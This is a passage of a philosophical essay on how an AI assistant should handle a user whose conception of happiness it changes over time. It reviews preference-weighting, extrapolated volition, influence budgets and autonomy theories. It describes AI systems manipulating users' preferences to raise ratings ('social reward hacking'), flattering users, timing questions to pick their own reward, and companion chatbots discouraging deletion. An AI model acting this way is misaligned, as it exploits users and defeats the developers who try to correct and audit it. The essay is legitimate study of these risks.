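The natural course can also be a bad one, since changes that AI didn't cause can still come from advertising, bad luck or a bullying employer. Suppose that without the assistant Mara would have become depressed by autumn and come to think that a good day is one on which nobody rings. The natural-shifts objective would have the assistant screen her calls from September, even if its company had kept her well. Similarly, if Bob would have picked up the conspiracy theories from a brother-in-law, the objective would have the AI start supplying them on the day Bob would have been persuaded.

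One reply is that the assistant isn't responsible for what would have happened anyway, and that a company has no mandate to improve on the way people's values develop. This has some force against an assistant with grand plans for Mara. It is less convincing when the assistant has to act on the bad conception, because the assistant itself screens her calls.

A better reply gives the natural course a smaller role. In their 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues treat it as one example of a "safe shift", a change they trust not to be especially harmful, and they don't claim that all other changes are bad. A large departure from it is a reason to investigate before releasing the system. The company would learn that users with the assistant come to value ease much sooner than they otherwise would, and someone would have to decide whether that was a harm or a well-earned rest.

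## The case for combining or idealising successive conceptions

Relying only on Mara's January conception of happiness ignores her in December, when she has to live through the evenings, and relying only on her December conception ignores her in January, when she asked for help. Whoever makes that decision could instead combine her two actual conceptions, giving each some weight, or work out what Mara would mean by happiness if she knew more and thought more clearly than she does in either month.

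### Adding up the selves

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, compares a person to a group whose members are her past, present and future selves. They may want different things, and whichever self faces a decision makes it on behalf of them all. She does this by giving each self a weight and adding up the weighted scores. If U_i is how highly her self at time i scores an outcome, and α_i is that self's weight, the outcome is worth

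Σ_i α_i U_i.

If she isn't sure what will happen, she averages over the possible outcomes using her present beliefs, so the selves pool their values but not their beliefs.

In one of the book's examples, Aneri can train as a police officer or become a conservation officer for her local council. She scores the police life at 2 and the conservation life at 6. But people who join the police tend to become more conformist, and if she did, she would score the police life at 18. If her future self has weight w, the police life is worth 2(1 − w) + 18w, which is more than 6 when w is above a quarter.

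The weighted sum can also favour an option that every contributing self ranks lower. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, imagines someone who scores becoming a parent at 128 and staying child-free at 120. If he becomes a parent, those scores will fall to 12 and 8. He prefers parenthood now, would still prefer it as a parent, and would slightly regret missing it if he stayed child-free. With three quarters of the weight on his present self, parenthood is worth 99, against 120 for staying as he is. This seems right, because it is better to have a good life with a slight regret than to be glad of having the less bad of two poor lives.

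Much depends on the weight each self gets. Pettigrew thinks that rationality puts few limits on these weights and that the limits that exist are closer to moral ones. Since a person chooses for all her selves, she should normally give each some weight, unless she finds a self's values abhorrent. A past self who made sacrifices may deserve more. Someone deciding whether to go to university can reasonably consider the wishes of her late grandmother, who gave up painting and country walks to teach her. Similarly, if Mara spent years of early mornings learning the language she translates from, her past self has some claim on her present self. A person may also give more weight to selves who share more of her memories and beliefs, or more of her values.

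The simplest way to combine the two conceptions for Mara's ten sessions is to score both options by each conception and take a weighted average. If the first conception has weight w and the second has weight 1 − w, a supporting session is worth 5w + 2(1 − w) and a soothing one is worth −4w + 9(1 − w). Supporting scores higher if w is more than 7/16, or about 44%.

Pettigrew's own rule differs slightly because, for each option, it counts only the selves who would exist if Mara took it. If she is supported, she never acquires the second conception, so no self in that life scores a supporting session at 2. Supporting is therefore worth 5 whatever the weights are, and it is the better option if w is more than 4/13, or about 31%.

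| Weight of the first conception | Soothing | Supporting, scored by both conceptions | Supporting, scored only by selves who would exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 77 | 23 | 50 |
| 0.4 | 38 | 32 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 35 | 50 |

At a weight of 0.4 the two methods disagree. Both assume that a point in January is worth the same as a point in December. Rescaling each conception instead, so that its worse option scores 0 and its better one scores 1, raises the threshold of 7/16 to 1/2. The threshold of 4/13 falls to zero, so supporting is the better option if the first conception has any weight.

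### Can the assistant create votes?

Combining a person's successive selves is a poor safeguard if the assistant can influence which conceptions those selves hold. Suppose each session counts as one self and all the selves have equal weight. If the assistant soothes Mara from the start, one self has the first conception and the assistant leads the other nine to the second, so w is 0.1. Soothing wins by 77 to 50, the same totals as under the real-time objective, so combining the selves has made no difference.

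Mara's past gives her some protection. If she had held the first conception for ten years before she got the assistant, and those years counted equally, she would have to hold the second for more than 22 years before it could outweigh the first. A child who gets an assistant at six has a much shorter past, and so less protection.

Pettigrew discusses the same difficulty as an objection to equal weights. Suppose someone scores her oppressive society at 2 and a reformed one at 4. She can campaign for the reform, or she can learn to like things as they are. If her past, present and future selves count equally, as three selves, giving up the campaign yields the higher total whenever she could get her future self to score the oppression above 8. Pettigrew calls such conclusions unpalatable in many cases and monstrous in others.

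His remedy is to give a self less weight the further its values are from those of the present self. This would make it harder for the assistant to gain by making Mara more enthusiastic. If it got her to score a soothing session at 90 instead of 9, the changed Mara's values would also be further from the present Mara's, so she would count for less.

But the present self changes too. An assistant that recalculates the weights every month from Mara's current view can lead her in twelve small steps to a conception of happiness that would have had little weight if the assistant had tried to get there in one. Pettigrew accepts that people's weights change and that others can exploit this, and he argues that being exploitable doesn't make a person irrational. That may be a fair defence of Mara, but it isn't a reason to give the method to a system that talks to her every night and gains from the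 result.

Pettigrew assumes that the weights add up to 1, and he notes that this is harmless only if the lives being compared contain the same number of selves. If they don't, the sum runs into the problems of population ethics. An assistant could raise the total by giving Mara more selves if the weights didn't have to add up to 1, and if they do, adding many contented selves reduces the share of the weight that goes to discontented ones. Either way, whoever decides where one self ends and the next begins has some control over the outcome.

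Developers would also have to find out what weights Mara uses, and she has probably never chosen any. Pettigrew thinks a government may steer people in this position only if it has strong evidence of how they would set the weights if they thought about it. Where there is no fact about how they would set them, steering lets a very powerful actor shape people's ends, which he considers an abuse even if they endorse those ends later. An AI company with a few hundred million users seems to be in much the same position as that government.

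### A veto for every conception

Carroll and colleagues suggest a rule that avoids weighting the conceptions. A policy is acceptable only if it scores at least as high as inaction under every conception the person could come to hold. The developers then discard any acceptable policy if another acceptable policy scores higher under at least one conception and no lower under the rest.

Suppose both of Mara's conceptions score inaction at 0. With n soothing sessions and 10 − n supporting ones, her first conception gives a total of 50 − 9n and her second gives 20 + 7n. The first total is negative if there are six or more soothing sessions, so the rule allows any number from zero to five. It can't choose among these, because each extra soothing session is better by her second conception and worse by her first.

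The rule deals with the problem of votes. Every conception Mara could reach has a veto, whether or not the assistant ever produces it, so the assistant gains nothing by producing more selves. But any conception within reach, however foolish, can block a good policy. In the example of Bob and the conspiracy theories, only inaction passes. Carroll and colleagues suggest that when a system has no unambiguously good option, its developers should ask whether to build it at all.

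### What a better-informed Mara would want

Combining conceptions takes each one as it stands, including its mistakes. If Mara undervalues rest in January because she has never had any, her error still carries weight in the combined result. Idealisation tries to correct such errors first.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, starts *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) with the case of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, when you know the diamond is in box B. Giving him box B goes against his request but gets him the diamond. Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should do something similar for humanity, by working out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be and had grown up closer together. The AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agreed.

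The philosopher Peter Railton gave an earlier account for a single person in *Moral Realism* (1986). In his example, Lonnie is travelling abroad, feels ill and craves milk, which reminds him of home. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids. Railton asks what the informed person would want his uninformed self to want, rather than what the informed person would want in his own position. The distinction matters for Mara because an ideally rational version of her might have no use for an assistant that asks how chapter four is going, but still see that the actual Mara needs one.

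An adviser like this could also reach a conception that Mara has never held. She might conclude that progress and ease both matter, in a proportion that neither January Mara nor December Mara has tried. Views that pick one of her actual conceptions don't allow for that.

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, want AI to be guided by people's aspirations rather than their momentary approval, but with less extrapolation. They argue that people say they want accurate and honest AI but reward agreement more reliably than correction, so training on their ratings produces flattery. They see the same gap outside AI, in people who say they want close relationships and peace of mind but pursue status and stay up late watching videos. They propose a fixed floor: the system's objective is to solve the user's actual problem competently, within the constraints of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness.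 Above that floor, the system should adapt to what different people value.

They make honesty a constraint because a system judged only by outcomes would find that some lies work, such as telling a runner she is readier for a marathon than she is. Similarly, Mara's assistant might get her to finish chapter four by telling her it was nearly done. Under their proposal, the assistant may choose what to emphasise and when to bring up bad news, but it may not make things up.

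The floor would improve the assistant considerably and stop it from praising weak chapters. But it doesn't determine whether a good day is one with ten pages done or one without strain. Kazeev and Phan say that the user's goal determines which outcome counts, and they treat disputes over the goal as legitimate trade-offs. That leaves open which goal counts when the user had one in January and has another in December. Mara's aspirations have changed along with her ratings, so an assistant told to follow her aspirations instead of her ratings would still have to choose between those she had in January and those she has in December.

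They reply to the charge that their floor is culturally biased by saying that each part of it is judged against something other than people's preferences. Accuracy, for instance, is judged against the facts. This is a reasonable defence, but it also means the floor can't be extended to happiness, which has no agreed outside benchmark. Kazeev and Phan criticise extrapolated volition for making what people would want the final test. An AI following it would deceive people if it concluded that their idealised selves would approve of a kindly deception.

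### Who sets the ideal conditions

Someone has to decide which of Mara's ways of thinking are errors before working out what an ideal Mara would want. Pettigrew gives the example of a worker who pays £140 a month into a pension when he could pay £200. The extra money would do him more good in retirement than it does now, but he keeps it because he cares much less about his retired self. Some theorists consider this lack of concern irrational, so their idealised worker would not have it and would pay £200. Others consider it permissible, so their idealised worker would still pay £140.

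Mara's case is similar. When she prefers a quiet evening now to a finished book in March, developers may regard this as a bias towards the present. If they remove that bias from the ideal Mara, she translates, and if they leave it in, she may well rest. The answer then depends largely on the developers' view of impatience, although it looks like a discovery about Mara. Pettigrew argues that where informed people disagree about what is rational, one should nearly always use the view of the person being influenced. But he notes that this person's view can change as a result of the choice.

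An AI could also be guided by what people want to want, in line with Yudkowsky's phrase about the people we wish we were. This sometimes helps. Pettigrew describes Giang, who values seriousness in everything but would like to care about it slightly less, and who expects to loosen up if he spends more time with a friend. An assistant that helped him do so would be following a wish he already has. But preferences about one's preferences often change along with the preferences themselves, as Pettigrew (2021) points out in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*. Asking Mara what she wants to want wouldn't resolve the disagreement between her earlier and later views, because those answers conflict too: in January she wanted to be someone who cared about pages, and in December she is glad to be someone who doesn't.

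### Would the reflections converge?

All this would matter less if every reasonable method led to the same conception of happiness. If January Mara and December Mara would agree after enough thought, nobody would have to choose between them, and small differences in the ideal conditions might not affect the result either.

Nobody can check this directly, because nobody can give either Mara unlimited time and information, but there are reasons to doubt it. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), David Sobel asks how an adviser could learn what very different lives are like from the inside. If she lives them in turn, the earlier lives may affect how she experiences the later ones. One could wipe her memory after each life and then restore all the memories together, but Sobel doubts that this would give her a single point of view from which to compare the lives.

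The ten-session example raises another difficulty, because soothing changes Mara permanently. Suppose the developers simulate a Mara who tries both kinds of session before giving her verdict. She will prefer soothing whichever kind she tries first. Her verdict is the same in either order only because the change is one-way, and Harman's drug would pass the same test. If a few productive evenings could move her back, her verdict would instead depend on which kind she tried last. So to trust her verdict, one would have to know that she was learning something along the way, as well as that the order made no difference.

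Yudkowsky proposes that the AI hold back where people's extrapolated wishes conflict. In Mara's case, it would act only where she would approve both after reflecting from her January conception of happiness and after reflecting from her December one, which is close to giving each conception a veto.

Even a correct ideal would be risky to maximise. Carroll and colleagues group extrapolated volition with other objectives that judge everything by one privileged set of evaluations. They note that pursuing such an objective can move the actual person away from it, as happened to the reluctant poet, and that people may be unable to reach the states of mind they aspire to. An assistant that arranged Mara's evenings to suit an ideally wise version of her could leave the actual Mara with a life that doesn't suit her.

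### Extrapolating the concept itself

Armstrong's concept extrapolation starts from the old concept of happiness instead of from an idealised person. He would first ask why people cared about happiness. If smiles no longer go with good feelings, we should keep the feelings, because we valued happiness as an inner state. If that doesn't settle the matter, he would turn to *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about how one's values should develop. His examples include consistency, simplicity, respect for the individual and analogy with other values.

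He applies this to people who can't form new memories. Ordinary happiness involves some continuity of experience, so one could say that they aren't truly happy, but his instinct is to widen the concept to include them. He would not include a simple program that prints "I am happy" for ever. The definition matters because, if an AI's reward depends on happiness, the AI can sacrifice the happiness of anyone the definition leaves out to its other goals.

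In Mara's case, consistency favours what she meant by happiness in January, but respect for the individual seems to favour what she means now. Armstrong expects such conflicts between meta-preferences. He would accept that the old concept has several legitimate extensions and have the AI follow a cautious mixture of them.

He also proposes a way for the AI to detect that it has this problem. It lists the candidate rewards r that could explain its training data and gives each a weight f(r), which is higher for simple candidates that match the data closely. Let m(r) be the best expected total it could get by pursuing r. The measure of splintering is

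Σ_r f(r) m(r) − m(Σ_r f(r) r).

The first term adds up the weighted results of pursuing each candidate separately, as if it were known to be right. The second is the best result a single policy can achieve by the weighted mixture. The difference is zero if the same policy is best by every candidate, and it grows as the candidates conflict more.

For Mara, the candidates are progress and ease. The best total is 50 when judged by progress and 90 when judged by ease. With weights of one half each, the first term is 25 + 45 = 70. Judged by the mixture, ten supporting sessions are worth 35 and ten soothing ones are worth 25, so the second term is the larger value, 35. The measure is 70 − 35 = 35. Once the measure passes the developers' threshold, the AI should stop treating its reward as settled. The developers should choose that threshold with the rating scale in mind, because the measure would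 double if Mara rated everything out of 20 instead of 10.

One cautious response is to choose the policy with the highest minimum score across the candidate conceptions. Armstrong suggests starting with a smoothed version of this rule. The strict version gives Mara two soothing sessions and eight supporting ones, which score 32 by progress and 34 by ease. Unlike the veto, it determines how many sessions of each kind she gets. But it treats the candidates as fixed and doesn't account for when the soothing happens, although the first soothing session changes what Mara means by happiness. Scored by the conception she has at the time, the ten sessions total 45 if the soothing comes at the end and only 21 if it comes at the beginning.

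### When asking stops helping

The other response is for the AI to ask questions, and Armstrong would have it choose ones that distinguish between the candidate conceptions of happiness it finds hardest to satisfy together. It might ask Mara to compare a tiring day when she finished ten pages with a pleasant day when she finished none.

This works as long as the AI doesn't know what she will say. Once it can predict how her answer will depend on when it asks, it can choose its own reward by timing the question so that she approves, like a child choosing which parent to ask.

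Armstrong's first remedy is to teach the AI which questions are manipulative. People would label a set of examples, and the AI would prefer questions that resemble the honest ones. It could also suggest new examples and ask whether they were manipulative. But people's answers would depend on how the AI phrased these questions too. A capable enough system could predict those answers as well, and could steer people's idea of manipulation along with their idea of happiness.

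At that point, Armstrong says, people have nothing left to teach the AI. It already knows any lesson they could give, or knows that it could have got them to give the opposite one. It has to complete the extrapolation by its own judgement, using what it learned earlier. Armstrong would add extra caution at the end, and he suspects that an AI that copies human caution will not be cautious enough.

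There may be no right answer about what Mara's values really were all along. Armstrong is sceptical that such an answer exists even for people who have never used an AI. Before reliable contraception, he says, people's values seemed to include both having children and enjoying sex, and contraception let them have the second without the first. By present standards this mostly looks like a faithful continuation of what people wanted, but some still disagree, and he thinks a survey taken beforehand would have had mixed results. In his view, when we say that people's true values survived such a change, we have partly chosen afterwards which values to count as the true ones.

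Mara could easily do the same. In December she might say that she had wanted ease from the start and that the pages were only a way of earning it. If the assistant had supported her instead, she might say that she had always been happiest at her desk. Both accounts are consistent with her January ratings.

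## The case for judging how the change came about

A singing teacher and a flatterer could both leave Mara with a new idea of a good day. She might have objected to either change beforehand and been glad of it afterward. Choosing her conception of happiness by its date can't separate the two cases, because her January conception counts against both and her December conception favors both. The fifth proposal is to judge the change by how it came about, including whether Mara understood how the assistant was changing her and could have stopped it. Courts already do something similar with wills. If a dying man leaves his house to his nurse, the judge asks what she told him and whether he could have refused her, without having to decide who deserves the house.

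### One set of numbers, two stories

Carroll and colleagues give a reason to think that people's scores alone can't show whether an AI should influence them. Bob's AI can expose him to conspiracy theories, and Diana's AI trainer can nudge her when she is tired. Bob and Diana give exactly the same scores before and after being influenced, yet many people would want Diana's AI to nudge her and Bob's to leave him alone. If those people are right, any objective that uses only the scores and how they change will get at least one of the cases wrong.

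One could object that the model should have included whatever makes the difference. Carroll and colleagues reply that developers would find it very hard to elicit and represent everything relevant, especially for a social media feed that influences people's hobbies, travel plans and politics.

As the stories stand, the processes are also alike, since each AI acts on someone who at that moment doesn't want it to. People probably side with the trainer because exercise is good for Diana and the conspiracy theories are false. The processes differ only if we add to the story, for example that Diana bought the trainer because she knows what she is like after work. So we judge some influence by its results, and a theory of good process won't match all of our judgments.

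### Happiness that is informed and autonomous

In *Welfare, happiness, and ethics*, Wayne Sumner (1996) argues that a person's welfare consists in authentic happiness. By this he means that she is satisfied with her life by her own priorities, and that her satisfaction is informed and autonomous.

The standard example for the first requirement is a businessman who believes that his family loves him and his company is thriving. In fact his wife is unfaithful, his children are nice to him so that they can borrow the car, and his partner is embezzling. In an earlier article, *Welfare, Happiness, and Pleasure*, Sumner explains that the deception matters to the man's own welfare because people care about how things are as well as how they seem. Otherwise they wouldn't be hurt and angry when they discover that their achievements or friendships were a sham. Sumner counts a person as informed when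 no further information would change her evaluation of her life, which allows for people who don't always prefer the truth.

For Mara, the test would be how she reacts to the full record of the year, including how often the assistant changed the subject when she mentioned the book. Her happiness amounted to welfare if it was autonomous and she still says the year was lovely, but not if she says it was a farce. Sumner leaves the reaction up to her. Bognar (2010) objects in *Authentic Happiness* that these conditions commit Sumner to an extreme form of subjectivism.

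Sumner adds the autonomy requirement to address adaptive preferences, such as those of the hopeless beggar and the dominated housewife, who may report satisfaction because indoctrination or exploitation has lowered their standards. Giving them more facts wouldn't necessarily help. In his view, such people have never had the opportunity to form values of their own.

Petersen (2008), in *What is it for a Life to go Well (or Badly)?*, finds a gap in this theory. Suppose you are happy but deceived for some years. You then learn the truth and decide that those years went badly. Later still, you know the same facts but your values have changed, and you decide that the years went well after all. Both later judgments are informed, and Sumner doesn't explain which has authority. Mara's case raises the same problem, because January Mara and December Mara could know all the same facts and still disagree.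 The theory must then rely mainly on its autonomy requirement to decide between them, and Sumner doesn't develop a full account of autonomy.

Petersen also suspects that uninformed experience should count for something. If a man holds a gun to your head and counts to ten, those seconds are terrible even if the gun turns out to be a toy. By the same reasoning, Mara's pleasant evenings were worth something to her even if she misunderstood why she was having them.

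### The history of a desire

The philosopher John Christman's account of autonomy could fill the gap. According to *Autonomous by default* (Quante, 2012), Christman starts from theories by Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin, which appeal to a person's higher-order attitudes towards her own desires, and adds a condition about how she acquired those desires. Alfred Mele quotes Christman's conditions in *History and Personal Autonomy*. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she didn't resist its development while attending to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had attended to it. Her lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection, and the reflection itself must be at least minimally rational.

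This account can identify a problem that a test of information can miss. Mara's assistant may never have told her anything false, but if it put on music whenever she began to wonder what had become of the book, it inhibited the reflection that might have led her to resist. The account also considers the months while she was changing. A friend could have asked Mara in April, when she still half cared about the pages, whether she minded caring less.

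Few people watch their desires this closely. In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman acknowledges that making self-reflection central seems to require more self-knowledge than most people can achieve. We can instead ask what Mara would have done if she had paid attention, but then someone has to guess the answer.

Nora Ammann applies a similar idea to AI in a series of essays, *The Value Change Problem*, arguing that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. An assistant that kept Mara exactly as she was in January could therefore be at fault too. Ammann borrows the word "legitimate" from political philosophy, where it concerns an institution's procedures. She illustrates it with three people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects that he is missing something and goes to concerts until he understands it. Elsa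 joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure on its members. Finley's video feed keeps showing jazz until Finley is obsessed with it.

Ammann considers Daniel's change legitimate and Elsa's illegitimate. The difference is how far each person directs the process and remains able to slow, stop or redirect it. Finley's case falls somewhere in between. Nobody pressured Finley, but Finley never set out to appreciate jazz, and the feed was serving its owner's commercial interests. Mara's case is closest to Finley's. Ammann accepts that the criterion will sometimes rule out a good result, such as everyone becoming peaceful because someone pressed a magic button.

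### An influence budget

Kanwal and Tran try to turn ideas like these into constraints that a machine could follow, an approach they call *constructive alignment*. They begin by dividing preferences into four layers. For Mara, these might be a short-term want for music at nine o'clock, the practical goal of finishing chapter four, her identity as a translator, and the value she places on achievement. Her short-term wants change every evening, which usually matters little, but a change in her identity or values could amount to a new conception of happiness.

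In their framework, the system pursues its best estimate of the person's well-being but may use only policies that satisfy five "meta-preferences", which limit how it may change her.

| Meta-preference | What it limits | What it might mean for Mara |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Conflict between her layers of preference | The assistant avoids evenings that she enjoys but that make her feel like a fraud as a translator |
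| Reflective endorsement | Dissatisfaction when she looks back | She doesn't wish in December that the year had gone differently |
| Bounded influence | How far and how fast her preferences move | The assistant doesn't turn a translator into someone who only wants ease |
| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors in the beliefs behind her preferences | The assistant doesn't praise weak chapters |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | Loss of options while the system is unsure what she wants | The assistant doesn't let her contract lapse on a guess |

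An assistant could satisfy the first two by completing the change. Once Mara no longer thinks of herself as a translator, the music conflicts with nothing. Kanwal and Tran add up conflict over time, so an assistant that changed her in a month could cause less total conflict than one that took a year. They also judge reflective endorsement by her preferences at the end, which the assistant may have shaped. They therefore rely heavily on bounded influence.

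To measure it, they compare the person's expected preferences at each step t under the system's policy π with those under a baseline policy π₀. If d is a measure of distance, the divergence is

Δ_t = d(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t]),

and the policy is acceptable only if

Σ_t Δ_t ≤ B and Δ_t ≤ δ_max for every t.

B is the *influence budget*, and δ_max is meant to limit the shift in any single step. The baseline doesn't have to be a world without AI. Kanwal and Tran suggest that for a tutoring system it could be a human tutor.

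In this example, Mara's idea of happiness is a number from 0 (all progress) to 1 (all ease), and without the assistant it would have stayed at 0. The cumulative limit, B, is 2, and the limit on her distance from that baseline, δ_max, is 0.3. If each session moves her by 0.01, she is at 0.19 after 19 sessions, and her distances after each session add up to 0.01 × (1 + 2 + … + 19) = 1.90. One more such session would bring the total to 2.10, which is over B. The cumulative limit therefore stops the drift at 0.19, well before she reaches δ_max.

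But the formula counts Mara's whole distance from the baseline at every step, so a lasting change adds to the total again every evening. If she stayed at 0.19 in the twentieth session, the total would be 2.09, which is also over budget. To keep within the budget, the assistant would have to move her back toward 0, whether or not she liked where she was. Kanwal and Tran describe the second limit as one on speed, but as written it caps her distance from the baseline, so she could jump to 0.3 in one session but could not reach 0.31 even by drifting there over ten years.

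Counting only movement against the budget would fit their description better. Mara would then use up a budget of 0.2 in 20 sessions and could stay where she was without exceeding it. But if the company renewed the budget every January and measured each year's movement from her position at that time, she could get from one end of the line to the other in five years.

The formula can also miss influence because it uses averages. If an assistant were equally likely to make Mara obsessive or idle, her expected position might not change, and the formula would then register no influence. Comparing the whole range of possible outcomes would fix this, but the developers would still have to decide how large a budget to allow, which Kanwal and Tran leave open. They also concede that limiting departures from a baseline is the wrong approach when the baseline itself involves addiction, discrimination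 or violence.

### What the relationship does to the user

A budget measures how much a person has changed, but it is a poor measure of what the change has done to her. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) concentrate on those effects in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*. They define *socioaffective alignment* as aligning a system with someone's goals while taking account of how the system and the person influence each other socially and emotionally. They warn of "social reward hacking", in which an AI uses social cues to shape a user's preferences and perceptions so that it gets longer conversations or better ratings, at the expense of her long-term well-being. They think this may be most worrying when neither the system nor the user intends it, because then there is no obvious attacker to guard against.

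Kirk and colleagues assess such relationships by three psychological needs: competence, autonomy and relatedness. For Mara, one could check whether she can still work out an idiom for herself, whether her choices are her own, and whether she still sees her sister. The first and third checks don't depend much on her current idea of happiness, so the assistant can't satisfy them as easily by changing that idea. But using them means assuming that skill and human company are good for her, which goes beyond judging how the change came about. The check on autonomy brings back the original problem, since Kirk and colleagues say that telling legitimate preference change from undue influence remains difficult in practice.

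*We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) proposes that providers offer at least one opt-in mode that developers train and test for long-term well-being. The user would choose whether the model acts as a concierge that does what she asks, a collaborator that thinks with her or a coach that challenges her. When the model disagreed with her, it would briefly explain why, and she could overrule it or switch modes. The developers would follow up days or weeks later to measure things like regret and progress toward her goals.

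The follow-ups are better than a rating at the end of each chat, but they don't remove the incentive to change people. If the company trains the assistant to reduce the regret Mara reports three weeks later, the assistant can do that by helping her finish the chapter or by getting her to stop minding that she hasn't. The right to overrule the model protects her from a coach that pushes too hard, but she has no reason to use it against an assistant that soothes her. Anderson and colleagues make a suggestion that is more useful here, which is for the system to watch for gradual drift. If a user keeps seeking reassurance or depends on the assistant for ordinary decisions, the system could point out the pattern and ask whether she wants a different mode. They admit that an opt-in design is still somewhat paternalistic, because defaults and labels also steer people.

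Under the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, whether a user's reliance is acceptable depends partly on whether she would endorse it on reflection. This is a sensible test for a shopkeeper who has the model write code for her website and doesn't want to learn how. It is less reliable for Mara, because her reliance may have changed what she would endorse.

Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, takes the firmest position, arguing that a system can become very good at satisfying wants it helped to create, and that satisfying an induced preference is not the same as flourishing. Ruan contrasts such a preference with an "informed, reflectively endorsed, and revisable commitment", but a preference can be both. Parents may induce a love of the piano in a child who later understands it, endorses it and could give it up. So the objection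 to Mara's year can't rest only on the assistant having induced her preference. It has to rest on the other conditions Ruan lists: whether she had meaningful options, understood the consequences, could refuse or leave, could still revise her ends, and had some say in how the system was run.

### Therapy, school, conversion and companionship

Therapy mostly does well by these criteria. Clients usually know that the therapist is trying to change how they see their lives, and they can stop going. But someone with severe depression may go along with treatment partly because she is too low to question it, which seems to violate Christman's condition about self-reflection. That is no reason to leave her depressed. It seems better to ask whether the treatment makes her more able to question it, for example whether she can tell the therapist he is wrong by the tenth session.

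Schooling does badly when judged by how it changes people. Children rarely choose their school, can't leave, and don't understand in advance what it will do to their values. Sumner's requirements exempt small children, who are not yet capable of autonomy, but not a fifteen-year-old. A defender of schooling could reply that she has many teachers who disagree with one another, that the public can inspect the curriculum, and that a good school teaches her to criticise it. An AI tutor that sees her alone every afternoon has none of these safeguards unless someone adds them. Using a human tutor as the baseline avoids penalising ordinary teaching, but it would also excuse an AI that taught girls to expect as little as their human teachers had taught them to expect.

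An advantage of the process view is that we can judge a religious conversion without deciding whether the religion is true. A conversion is acceptable if it follows years of reading and argument, but not if recruiters kept the convert short of sleep and away from her family. Sudden conversions are harder to judge. A limit on how quickly people may change would count against a conversion brought about by a single conversation with a chatbot, even if the convert thinks it is the truest thing she has ever done.

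Devout people may also be unable to imagine giving up their faith. Ruan's demand that commitments be revisable seems to make this a defect. But on Christman's later view, according to a review of his book *The Politics of Persons*, a person is autonomous if sustained reflection wouldn't alienate her from her way of life, even if she lacks the psychological ability to change it. One way to reconcile the two views is to ask what would happen if she tried to leave, because a church that would let her go and stay friendly with her is different from one that would turn her children against her.

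A companion chatbot can pass this test at first and fail it later. Suppose a lonely man installs one, knowing that it is software, and feels better. After a year he thinks good company means someone who never disagrees with him, and he has stopped phoning his friends. He chose the app and can delete it at any time. But Kirk and colleagues report that Replika's companion chatbots have tried to dissuade users from deleting the app, and that users of such services have grieved when companies shut them down. Deleting the app becomes more painful over the year, so his consent on the first day is weak evidence that he is still free at the end of it. A human friend is also painful to lose, but a friend sometimes needs something from him or tells him he is being unfair, which makes him less likely to come to expect company without friction.

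### Wearing down the safeguards

Asking people what counts as manipulation causes the same problem here as it did for Armstrong's proposal. By December Mara might describe the assistant's habit of changing the subject as tact. If the developers ask her whether the process was fair, the process will have helped shape her answer.

The best reply is to rely less on her opinion. An auditor can check the logs for how often the assistant changed the subject, and can also check what the company disclosed and what happens when users try to cancel. Garnett's theory in *The Autonomous Life* suits this approach. He holds that a person is autonomous to the extent that it is difficult for others to subject her to their wills. Legal protection, a sense of her own worth and a capacity for critical reflection all matter because they make her harder to control. On this view, a contented user lacks autonomy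 if the company can steer her wherever it likes, even if she sincerely approves.

Garnett's view also helps answer the objection that an assistant can produce reflective endorsement, because it doesn't treat endorsement as proof. Kanwal and Tran's framework partly answers it too. A policy must meet all five constraints, so Mara's approval in December counts only if the assistant has kept within its influence budget. This works if the budget is small compared with the change needed to win her approval, but if she was already wavering in January, a permitted nudge might be enough.

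Auditors and legislators use assistants too, so over a decade their standards for undue influence could shift along with everyone else's. Writing the standards down and making them slow to change would help, but it could also lock in the first drafters' mistakes.

Small steps are a problem even for an honest process. Suppose the assistant asks Mara every month whether she is comfortable with how her evenings have changed. Each month she approves of a little more music than the month before, until her evenings no longer include the book. She has consented to every step without ever considering the whole change. Someone could instead show her the January record each time. That requires a fixed point of comparison, either her earlier conception or an estimate of what she would have meant without the assistant, and both come from rivals of the process view. But the process view needs that point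 only as a prompt to ask Mara what happened, and the assistant doesn't have to return her to it.

### After a bad process

Suppose an investigation finds that the assistant wore down Mara's interest in the book in ways she didn't understand and would have resisted. The developers still have to decide what it should do next. Secretly restoring her old idea of happiness would be another change made without her knowledge, but carrying on as before would let the company keep benefiting from the first one.

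The obvious course is to tell her what happened, stop the assistant from trying to influence the outcome, and let her reconsider with people it hasn't influenced, such as her sister or her editor. This gives her back some control, but she would still be reconsidering after a year of the assistant's influence. Meanwhile the assistant needs some standard for a good evening. Judging how Mara's conception of happiness changed can show that her present ratings are suspect, but it doesn't provide anything to replace them. Kanwal and Tran's system also needs a standard, because it still has to maximise an estimate of her well-being within its five limits.

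## Does the meaning of happiness change, or only the use of the scale?

All five proposals for choosing an anchor assume that Mara means something different by happiness in December than she did in January. If she has only recalibrated, her January target still applies, and the developers can correct her ratings instead of choosing an anchor. Researchers have spent decades trying to tell recalibration from a change of meaning, mostly in patients and in national surveys.

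### Looking back at the earlier state

Howard and his colleagues, who coined the term "response shift", also devised the *then-test*. Suppose Mara rates her life at 6 in January and at 6 again in December. In December, a researcher also asks her to rate January again by her current standard, and she gives it a 4. The lower rating for the same month suggests that her standard has become stricter by 2 points. By that stricter standard, her life has improved from 4 to 6, although her two original ratings show no change.

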